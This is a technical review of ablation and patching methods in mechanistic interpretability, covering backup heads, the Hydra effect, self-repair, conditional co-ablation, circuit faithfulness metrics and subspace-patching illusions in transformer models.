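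The definition also counts a component as a cause when another component cancels its effect. Suppose A = 3, B = −A and $Y = A + B$, so the output is 0 whatever A is. Holding B at −3 and setting A to 0 gives −3. A's value therefore counts as a cause of the output being 0, although changing A and letting B respond would not change the output. Passing the test shows that A contributed to the sum, but not that its contribution was useful to the network.

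### Mueller's warning to interpretability researchers

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that single ablations systematically miss redundant causes. In one example, two neurons both raise the activation of a third, whose response levels off. Suppose, for illustration, that each neuron adds 4 to the input of a logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With both neurons, the activation is 0.9997. Without one of them it is 0.982, a drop that would fall below most thresholds, and without both it is 0.5.

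Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption and says that simple ablations would find the active component but miss the backup. That is true only if the backup compensates imperfectly. In the Replacement network, B compensates fully when A is ablated, so ablating A reveals neither component.

A null result can also arise without redundancy, because counterfactual dependence is not transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component may strongly affect a later component but not the final answer. In such cases, it helps to measure something between the frozen component and the final answer.

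Mueller did this with a circuit that other researchers had found in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit included an attention feature in layer 3 that helps to continue numbered lists, but nothing in the circuit explained how the model computed that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome and found a chain of features in which those in the first layer detected particular numbers, those in the next detected sequences of numbers, and later ones detected increasing sequences.

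To find redundant causes, Mueller recommends ablating sets of components, chosen by a greedy search because nobody can test every combination. Injecting activations into inactive components can also reveal a component that is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary. More varied prompts help too, because a detector of geographical terms and a detector of political terms may be interchangeable when the model has to name a country but behave differently on other prompts.

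Mueller argues that missing even a few components could do harm, because the omissions would be biased if networks encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. This seems right, but Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Contributions usually add up, in which case each component has a measurable effect of its own. There is much better evidence for components that respond to an ablation than for simultaneous overdetermination.

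### The Hydra effect

After Wang and colleagues came across the backup heads in GPT-2 small, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a model of about 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much its output added directly to the logit of the model's preferred token, then how far that logit fell when they replaced the output with its value on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, since the ablation might also disrupt later layers.

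To see why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all later layers. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more after they ablated attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Most other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLP layers had been lowering the preferred token's logit, which they call erasure, and these layers lowered it less after the ablation.

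The two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. Compensation was also close to proportional to the direct effect across prompts, with a linear fit at layer 23 of 32 explaining 92% of the variance. Almost all the response to ablating that layer came from MLPs erasing less, so much of the apparent takeover was reduced suppression.

The study also ruled out one explanation of why networks can do this. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, might teach it to keep spare components, but the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would reward robustness.

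### Self-repair on ordinary text

Whole layers and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on The Pile, a large collection of general text. With Pythia-1B they used a million tokens. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

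where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens there was very little, and on others the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head. Rushing and Nanda conclude that it is unlikely that a single mechanism explains self-repair.

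One mechanism they identified, rescaling by the final normalisation, involves no other component taking over. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shrinks the divisor from $S$ to $S'$ and enlarges everything that is left:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in the divisor offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 lost by removing the head, or 38%.

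On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head mattered most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a meaningful average.

The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda studied is anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the early component also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the formula counts the other $0.7x$ as self-repair. They traced much of the repair in the last MLP layer to a few such neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The most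 responsive neurons differed between prompts, though. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Rushing and Nanda also question whether backup name movers are a distinct kind of head. On more general text, these heads sometimes move names while the regular name movers are intact. They also start to move names when given the residual stream that the regular name movers read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an earlier component writes a signal that a name needs moving, and that the first head able to move it does so and writes that this has been done. Removing that head leaves the signal for a later one. They note that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired in the same way, which is evidence against this as a general account.

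For circuit discovery, partial repair is less damaging than complete repair. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when compensation hides part of their effect. Heads near the threshold are more likely to be misclassified.

### Finding components that matter only after an ablation

Gong and colleagues developed a method, conditional co-ablation, for finding the components that compensate, such as those that limit the damage from removing the three name movers to 0.28 of a 2.57 logit difference. The method takes a set of removed components $S$ and asks which other components matter more once $S$ has gone. Let $z_0$ be the intact model's logits and $z_M$ the logits after ablating a set $M$. For a candidate $u$, the effects with $S$ present and with $S$ removed are

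$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}.$$

The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar v)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives token $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average of the $v_i$ weighted by those probabilities. Changes to the logits of likely tokens therefore get more weight, and a change that raises every logit equally contributes nothing. Subtracting $\mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$ prevents a head from scoring highly just because it was already important.

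Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model may not be enough to find a backup. Let $q$ be 1 while the name movers are present and 0 after their removal, let $b$ be the backup's activation, and let the strength of the right answer be

$$q + (1 - q)\,b.$$

Another component, $n$, does not appear in the formula. Both $b$ and $n$ have an activation of 1. While $q = 1$, the answer's strength is 1 whatever either of them does, so ablating either has no effect, and the derivative for each (how much the output responds to a small change) is zero. No score computed only from activation, ablation effect and derivative can distinguish $b$ from $n$. When $q = 0$, ablating $b$ reduces the strength from 1 to 0, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

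The paper calls $b$ dormant, but its activation is 1 both before and after the removal. For values of 0 and 1, the formula is "$q$ or $b$", so this is the Duplicate network. Holding $b$ at its intact activation after removing the name movers would not reduce performance. Both duplicates and replacements can score highly, so a further freezing experiment is needed to distinguish them.

A second proposition connects the score to interactions. The change in a candidate's effect, $\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u$, equals the sum of the candidate's interactions with each member of $S$, each pair of members, and so on. When $S$ contains one component, this sum is the interaction defined at the start of this section. Two ablations per candidate therefore measure the total without testing every combination, although interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

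Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight documented backups and the other 133 heads outside $S$. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a ranking places a random backup above a random head from the other 133, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the ranking uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
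| Size of the head's effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| The same, with normalisation divisors frozen | 0.983 |
| Growth after removing three other heads instead | 0.40 |

The last row covers 16 trios of heads, chosen from 5,000 random trios as the best matches to the name movers in damage, change in output and depth. These trios failed, which shows that the method responds to which heads are missing rather than to damage in general. Freezing the divisors improved the ranking, so rescaling does not explain the result either.

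An AUC of 0.941 still allows many false positives when only 8 of 141 heads are backups. Average precision, which is more sensitive to errors near the top of the list, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best score from the intact model. That is a large improvement, but several non-backup heads still rank above some of the backups.

The score measures only the size of an effect, so a head that does more harm after the removal could also rank highly. To check that the chosen heads were helping, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their intact outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads and 0.03 for the heads with the largest effects after removal alone. The random sets had a spread of 0.37, so holding some of them fixed may have done nearly as much damage as holding the documented backups,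 which lowered the logit difference by 0.57.

Other tests gave weaker results. Gong and colleagues report that knocking out their chosen heads along with the name movers closely reproduces the effect of knocking out the documented backups. The output probabilities were similar, but the logit difference was off by 0.99, not much better than the 1.24 for random heads. They also compared the score with the repair each head carried out, in 12 cases involving four kinds of head. The correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12. The method is good at finding candidates in a circuit where someone already knows which components to remove first.

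### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components already respond to the signal in the intact model, and that an ablation only changes how much signal they receive. They call this a standing counterweight. On this account, "backup" is a misleading term, because it suggests a component that stays inactive until another fails.

They tested the idea on the four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons, the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They set the core to a series of doses, including +1 (its normal value), 0 (neutral) and −1 (its value for the opposite answer). At each dose they measured the contribution $E_r$ of some later direction $r$. This is how much the logit difference in favour of the right verdict falls when $r$ takes the value it would have on the opposite statement, with the core dosed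 in that run too. A positive contribution supports the right verdict. They propose that

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose, $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution at a dose of 0, and $\gamma_r$ is the fixed rate at which the contribution changes with the core's signal. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, $r$ contributes more as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If $\gamma_r$ is positive, $r$ passes the signal on and is a relay.

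For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted line for its contribution is $E = -1.79 - 1.16\lambda$. The neuron contributes −2.95 in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$), −1.79 when the core is neutral ($\lambda = 0$) and −0.63 when the core has the opposite value ($\lambda = -1$). It opposes the right verdict in all three cases, but neutralising the core raises its contribution by 1.16, which would count as self-repair in a deletion study.

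Of 81 directions that could receive the core's signal, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues count these 68 as following the law because their slopes passed this test, but the test does not check whether the response is linear. The better evidence for linearity comes from doses they held back. They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

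That test has limits, most of which the paper states. The held-back doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would predict them well, and a quadratic had about a sixth of the line's squared error. The response levels off beyond −1. The main experiments cover one task, at one token position, and only directions chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere.

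The test on GPT-2 small partly answers this last worry, because Wang and colleagues had chosen most of the heads years earlier. Ahmad and colleagues dosed name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together. The seven later heads that followed the law all had negative slopes, but the slope was −0.89 for 10.7, a negative name mover, and no stronger than −0.13 for any backup head. The other negative name mover, 11.10, at first had a curved response. When they held 10.7 at its dosed value along with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27, so compensation by 10.7 had been hiding the response of 11.10.

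A head with a negative slope can still favour the right answer in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the documented backups' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from +0.57 to +1.68. The backups were already helping before the removal, so "counterweight" describes how they respond to the name movers, not which answer they favour.

Ahmad and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they claim that self-repair has a single explanation. They calculate that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. But that figure comes from swapping the core's values, which need not shrink the residual stream, and they say it does not carry over to deletions. The rescaling that Rushing and Nanda measured is therefore still a separate source of repair in ordinary ablations.

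### Telling a switch from a slope

In one sense every backup is standing, because the weights are fixed during a run and already determine how each component will respond to any ablation. The disagreement is about the shape of that response. In the Replacement network, B = 2 − A. In a switching version, B stays at 0 until A falls below 0.5 and then jumps to 2. Both networks give $Y = 2$ when A is 2 and when A is 0, so zero ablation cannot distinguish them. Setting A to 1 can, because the Replacement network still gives 2, while the switching version gives 1 because B is still 0.

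Researchers should look at this curve for single prompts, because averaging over prompts can make abrupt switches look like a gradual response. Suppose that as the dose falls from 1 to −1, a component switches on at ¾ on one prompt, ¼ on another, −¼ on a third and −¾ on a fourth. At doses of 1, ½, 0, −½ and −1, the proportion of prompts on which it has switched on is 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. These proportions form a straight line, although no prompt shows a gradual response. Ahmad and colleagues scored their held-back doses on averages over hundreds of prompts, so their results don't rule out abrupt switching on individual prompts.

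If the compensating component is dormant in the intact model, ablating it there should change nothing. If it opposes the right answer, ablating it should raise the logit difference, and if it already helps, ablating it should lower the logit difference. Holding the component at its intact output after the main ablation is less useful for telling these cases apart, because it prevents a dormant component from becoming active and an opposing one from opposing less. The score drops in both cases, so the 0.90 loss that Gong and colleagues found is compatible with either.

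Existing results suggest that compensation is graded. In the Chinchilla model, it was nearly proportional to the lost direct effect, and Gong and colleagues found that the backups responded more strongly with each additional name mover removed. But Rushing and Nanda's results for single tokens were so noisy that a fixed slope may describe a component's average behaviour without predicting its response to a particular prompt.

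### After a joint ablation

If ablating A does nothing, the researcher can ablate A and B together and compare the damage with that from ablating B alone. If the joint ablation does more damage, A can support the behaviour when B is missing. If the damage is the same, as in the Idle network, B was not compensating for the loss of A. Larger ablations tend to do more damage anyway, so the researcher should also ablate B together with random components that resemble A.

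If removing two components together has no effect, a third may still be compensating for them. Suppose $Y$ is the largest of three outputs, each equal to 2. Removing any one or two of them would change nothing, but removing all three would reduce $Y$ to 0. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 trios, not counting MLPs. Methods such as conditional co-ablation narrow the search, but only after the researcher has chosen a set of components to remove.

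Breaking a behaviour by ablating two components together doesn't show which one was producing it in the intact run. In the Replacement network, the behaviour survives when either A or B is ablated alone and fails when both are, although A writes the whole answer in the intact run and B writes nothing. To tell them apart, the researcher has to look at their direct effects in the intact run.

Calling a component irrelevant implies that removing it would make no difference, whichever other components were also missing, and no practical set of experiments can test every combination. A researcher can instead report the largest effect consistent with the data. For example, ablating A might change the logit difference by less than 0.05 on the tested prompts, both in the intact model and after removing the five components most likely to compensate, with the normalisation divisors frozen. That would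 be good evidence that neither those five components nor rescaling was masking a larger contribution from A.

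## What does restoring or isolating a component show?

Ablation tests whether a network can do without a component. When any of three other experiments succeeds, researchers report that the component is sufficient, but the rest of the network contributes something different in each experiment.

| Experiment | What the researcher does | What the rest of the network still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring (denoising) | Copies a component's clean value into a corrupted run | Its ordinary processing of the corrupted prompt, and every route by which later components can pass the clean value on |
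| Isolating | Runs the clean prompt with everything outside a circuit ablated | The replacement values, and the fixed steps that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores |
| Driving | Forces a component to a value that should produce the behaviour, on a prompt that doesn't normally produce it | Its ordinary processing of that prompt, including components that favour a different output |

A restoration test can be much easier to pass than an isolation test. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, put the clean outputs of GPT-2 small's three name movers into corrupted runs and recovered an average of 96.4% of the gap in logit difference between corrupted and clean runs. Wang and colleagues isolated their whole 26-head circuit and kept only 87% of the model's logit difference, even though they left every MLP running. The three heads seem to score higher because their clean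 outputs already contain the right name. Other heads selected that name during the clean run, whereas an isolated circuit has to select it itself.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three standards for an isolated circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ runs normally, $M$ the whole model, and $C \setminus K$ the circuit with the components in $K$ ablated as well. The circuit is

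- faithful if $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$;
- complete if $F(C \setminus K)$ is close to $F(M \setminus K)$ for every set $K$ of its components, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage;
- minimal if, for every component $v$ in it, there is some set $K$ of its other components such that removing $v$ from $C \setminus K$ changes $F$ substantially.

The Duplicate network shows why faithfulness is not enough. Its output is the larger of A and B, which both equal 2. A alone is a faithful circuit because it outputs 2, like the whole network. But it is not complete, because ablating A reduces the circuit's output to 0 while the network still outputs 2. The circuit {A, B} is complete. It is also minimal, because removing B changes the output once A has been removed, even though removing B alone changes nothing.

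Nobody can check every set $K$ in a large circuit, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists a test that needs less computation. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt and restores everything outside the circuit. If the circuit includes everything that can produce the behaviour, the answer should stay wrong. If the circuit is A alone, restoring B brings the right answer back, which shows that the circuit left out B.

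Scores for faithfulness usually take the form of a fraction. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated model.

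The bottom of this scale depends on the ablation. Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 3.5 and an isolated circuit's is 0, meaning it gives Mary and John equal logits. If the replacement values come from a sentence with the names swapped, the fully ablated model's logit difference, $m(\varnothing)$, will be about −3.5, and the circuit scores (0 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.5. If the replacement values are averages that favour neither name, $m(\varnothing)$ is about 0 and so is the circuit's score.

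### How far the scores move

Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the indirect-object circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, changing one part of the procedure at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate every connection outside the circuit, instead of every head outside it | Rises to nearly 150% |
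| Use values from single prompts instead of means | Falls, clearly so when ablating heads |
| Ablate at every token position, not just those outside the circuit | Falls |
| Calculate the means from more prompts | Rises steadily |
| Test only sentences that name the giver first | Higher than for the other sentences |
| Average the percentages for single prompts, instead of dividing one average by another | Rises substantially |

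The figure of nearly 150% comes from the forum version of *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. It is the most awkward result for Wang and colleagues because they had described their circuit as a set of connections. Ablating the heads outside the circuit leaves all the connections between the heads inside it, including some they did not propose, such as those from the previous-token heads to the name movers. Cutting those connections too tests the proposal more exactly, and the circuit then favours the right name far more strongly than the full model does.

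The order of averaging matters because the model's logit difference varies across prompts. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2, dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Miller and colleagues call the second method more natural, but it gives enormous weight to prompts on which the model's logit difference is close to zero. Some of their scores for single prompts exceed 10,000%, which probably reflects tiny denominators more than faults in the circuit. The range of scores for the middle half of the prompts, which was as wide as 50 percentage points, is stronger evidence of variation. A circuit can therefore match the model on average without matching it on many individual prompts.

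Other circuits show the same sensitivity. One in a small attention-only transformer completes documentation for computer code. It scored 58% in the original test, compared with 56% for the full model, but its score fell sharply when Miller and colleagues ablated all the token positions that the circuit did not specify. Another, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to zero when they replaced mean values with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The fully ablated model also scores zero in that test, compared with about 33% under mean ablation, because the inserted values favour a particular wrong sport. The result doesn't refute the original study, which was meant only to locate the recall of facts.

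In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the model's. The indirect-object and documentation circuits both failed on ordinary inputs from the tasks they were supposed to explain.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not determine a best circuit, because "the ablation partly determines the task". Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer that other researchers compiled from a known program, which calculates the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which preserves it. An earlier study had run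 three automatic search methods with resample ablation but compared their results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three had seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit for resample ablation as the standard, and made all three methods ablate connections, each recovered it perfectly.

In the forum discussion, one commenter replied that if a question is clear enough, it determines which ablation is correct. For example, zero ablation suits the question of how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. Miller and colleagues agreed that this was their point. Another commenter noted that "mean ablation" is not fully defined until the researcher says which texts the mean is taken over. Averaging over general web text would remove even the information that a name should come next.

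The commenters also disagreed about whether mean ablation is just a way to approximate averaging the output over many corrupted prompts using less compute. The two can differ when later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a component writes 2 on half the corrupted prompts and −2 on the other half, and a later unit passes on positive values and turns negative ones into 0. Inserting the mean gives 0, while averaging over the separate insertions gives 1.

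However, not every change in the table above redefines the task. Ablating connections instead of heads tests a different proposal, and zeroing instead of averaging changes what the circuit must compute. Calculating a mean from too few prompts only measures the intended quantity badly, because a noisy mean can favour particular names. Researchers have no reason to keep a noisy mean, whichever task they want to explain.

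Later benchmarks have mostly responded by fixing these choices. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues pair every prompt with a fixed corrupted prompt, and accept that the pairing largely defines the task. They also separate two aims that researchers had both called faithfulness. Their first measure is the area under the curve of $f$ as the circuit grows from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, which rewards finding components that help. Their second is the area between that curve and 1, which rewards matching the model and penalises both overshooting and falling short. Both measures cover many circuit sizes, so a method scores well only if its small circuits work. This replaces a separate test of minimality.

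Evaluating every circuit with the same ablation makes methods comparable but doesn't show that the ablation is the right one. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a fast method for estimating each connection's effect scored 0.03 on the second measure, where 0 is perfect, when it used values from the paired prompts. It scored 0.29 with mean values and 0.30 with optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues had expected this advantage for paired values because the benchmark also uses them to evaluate circuits. The advantage disappeared in a model they trained to contain a known circuit, where the method's chance of ranking a real connection above a spurious one was 0.73 with paired values, 0.78 with means and 0.77 with optimal constants.

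Later work, including *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), has adopted both measures, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the second. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the second measure penalises methods for correctly finding components that oppose the right answer, because including them early makes small circuits score poorly. The objection is fair for small circuits, but leaving those components out of a larger circuit can make it overshoot, which the measure also penalises.

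None of these scores rules out accidental agreement. A comment on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* points out that, in a large network, someone can choose what to ablate so that the removed contributions cancel. Suppose five components contribute 3, −3, 1, 1 and 1 to an output of 3. The first component alone is a perfectly faithful circuit on that prompt, because the other four add up to 0. If the last three each contribute −1 on another prompt, the network outputs −3 but the circuit still outputs 3. The commenter suggests ablating components at random or partially, which makes exact cancellation harder to arrange.

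### Sampling error and repeated checking

A faithfulness score is also an average over a limited sample of prompts. Researchers often watch the average as it accumulates and stop when it looks good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which have at least a 95% chance of containing the true average at every check. For scores between 0 and 1, after $n$ tests, the simplest versions have half-widths of

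$$\text{one planned check: } \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} \qquad\qquad \text{any number of checks: } \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \quad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error, and the $\delta_n$ divide it among all possible stopping points. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 2,000 tests, allowing checks at any time widens the margin from 0.030 to 0.070.

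A second method reduces the margin to about 0.005. It places imaginary bets against each candidate value of the average and rejects a value once the bets against it have multiplied the stake by 20. The method works well when scores vary little, as they did for the restored name movers. Asiaee needed 110 tests to establish that the three heads recover at least 90% of the gap. For a set of 13 heads, the betting method took 102 tests and the simpler method took 1,875.

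Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, which would bias the average. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting the results. If an intervention is drawn four times as often as the stated plan requires, each of its results counts for a quarter. Some draws always follow the stated plan, so no weight can become very large. In one experiment on an image classifier, this sampling raised the number of tests needed to certify a good score from 64 to 131, but Asiaee found it more useful for finding failures. A researcher who reports the best of many candidates needs a further correction. The simplest is to divide the permitted error by the number of candidates. With a total permitted error of 0.05, a search over 144 heads would allow each head an error of 0.05 / 144.

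These methods make the estimate reliable, but researchers must still choose what to estimate. One compressed version of the image classifier agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of receiving a value from another image, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. More sampling cannot show which figure matters. Asiaee also caps each prompt's recovery at 100%, so overshooting of the kind Miller and colleagues found would count as a perfect score.

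### A protein circuit on its own

In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) ran all three kinds of sufficiency experiment on ESM2-8M, a six-layer transformer that predicts hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Proteins usually begin with methionine, and the model predicted methionine for a hidden first position in 57 of 63 test sequences. In the other six, which repeat a single amino acid, it predicted the repeated one.

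For the isolating experiment, they set everything outside a proposed circuit to zero. At first they did this only at the hidden position, and two attention heads, one in layer 1 and one in layer 6, were enough to predict methionine every time. But the rest of the network was still processing every other position, including a marker at the start of the sequence, which the layer-6 head reads. When they zeroed components at all positions and kept only the attention in layers 1 and 6, the model never predicted methionine. Keeping three early MLPs at the start marker, and the attention in those two layers at the hidden position, raised the rate to 80.4%. The two heads were therefore sufficient only when other components had processed the start marker.

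With the early MLPs active at both the marker and the hidden position, the isolated circuit predicted methionine at the first position 100% of the time, as did the full model on the same sequences. A faithfulness score based only on first positions would therefore be perfect. But at positions further inside the protein, the circuit predicted methionine 41% of the time, while the full model never did. Jedryszek and Crook conclude that the circuit promotes methionine everywhere and that other circuits normally outweigh it inside the protein.

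Zeroing so much of the network could also have caused some of those errors by putting the circuit in an off-distribution state. But other evidence supports competition. When the researchers placed a growing chain of alanine after a hidden first position, the logit for methionine stayed roughly constant while the logit for alanine rose, overtaking methionine's after nine or ten residues. They have not yet identified the competing circuits. A more direct test would be to restore candidates to the isolated circuit one at a time and check whether the 41% falls.

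The restoring experiment used runs in which the hidden position was inside the protein. Replacing the layer-6 head's query with its query from a run where the hidden position came first made the model predict methionine 93% of the time. The driving experiment inserted the same head's activations from sequences where the model predicts methionine into the six repetitive sequences. None of the six predictions changed to methionine.

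Jedryszek and Crook describe this last experiment as artificially strengthening the circuit, and take its failure as evidence that competition decides the outcome. But they also report that the circuit's signal at the first position is roughly constant across sequences, so the inserted activations may have been hardly stronger than the ones they replaced. Scaling up the head's output in steps would show how much stronger it must be to determine the outcome.

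### Restoring a single direction

Researchers often restore only one direction in a component's activation instead of the whole activation. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on two inputs and $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the output by a route that ordinary inputs never use. Their example is a network with three hidden units. On an input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The first unit is inert, because nothing reads it. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. The third does the work. Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the inert and dormant units:

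1. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so their projections on $v$ are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$. The difference, $4/\sqrt{2}$, comes entirely from the inert unit.
2. The patch adds this difference along $v$, which puts 2 into each of the first two units.
3. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5.

The output is exactly what patching the third unit would give, although the third unit hasn't changed. The inert unit's value differs between the inputs, and that difference changes the output through the dormant unit.

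Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP so that patching along it would make the model respond as if the two names were swapped. That MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on its output. They also trained a direction in the residual stream after the same layer.

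| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the inert part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Only the rest of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Removing the inert part of the MLP direction eliminated most of the direction's effect, even though that part has no effect by itself. The whole MLP did not push the answer towards the other name.

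### The reply, and what remains

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these results are discoveries about distributed representations, not illusions.

They first test the toy network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine route, by removing the inert part of its direction. Part of this direction is inert too, because changes to the second and third units can cancel in the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the genuine direction fails the test.

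That calculation leaves the remaining direction at its reduced length, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. With the correct length, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third unit passes. The misleading direction also passes, because its remaining part points the same way. Wu and colleagues are right that the test is unreliable in this network, but for a different reason. The network has only one output, so the test cannot distinguish between any two effective directions. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% is more informative.

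Wu and colleagues also argue that ordinary inputs can have components along inert directions, so mixtures of this kind are a normal feature of the geometry. The toy network can also be described as computing $x - x + x$, with two equally good copies of the input. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between genuine and dormant directions is artificial in the toy network, where a change of coordinates can swap them. They reply that a similar change in GPT-2 would have to mix the activations of different components, such as the MLP and the residual stream.

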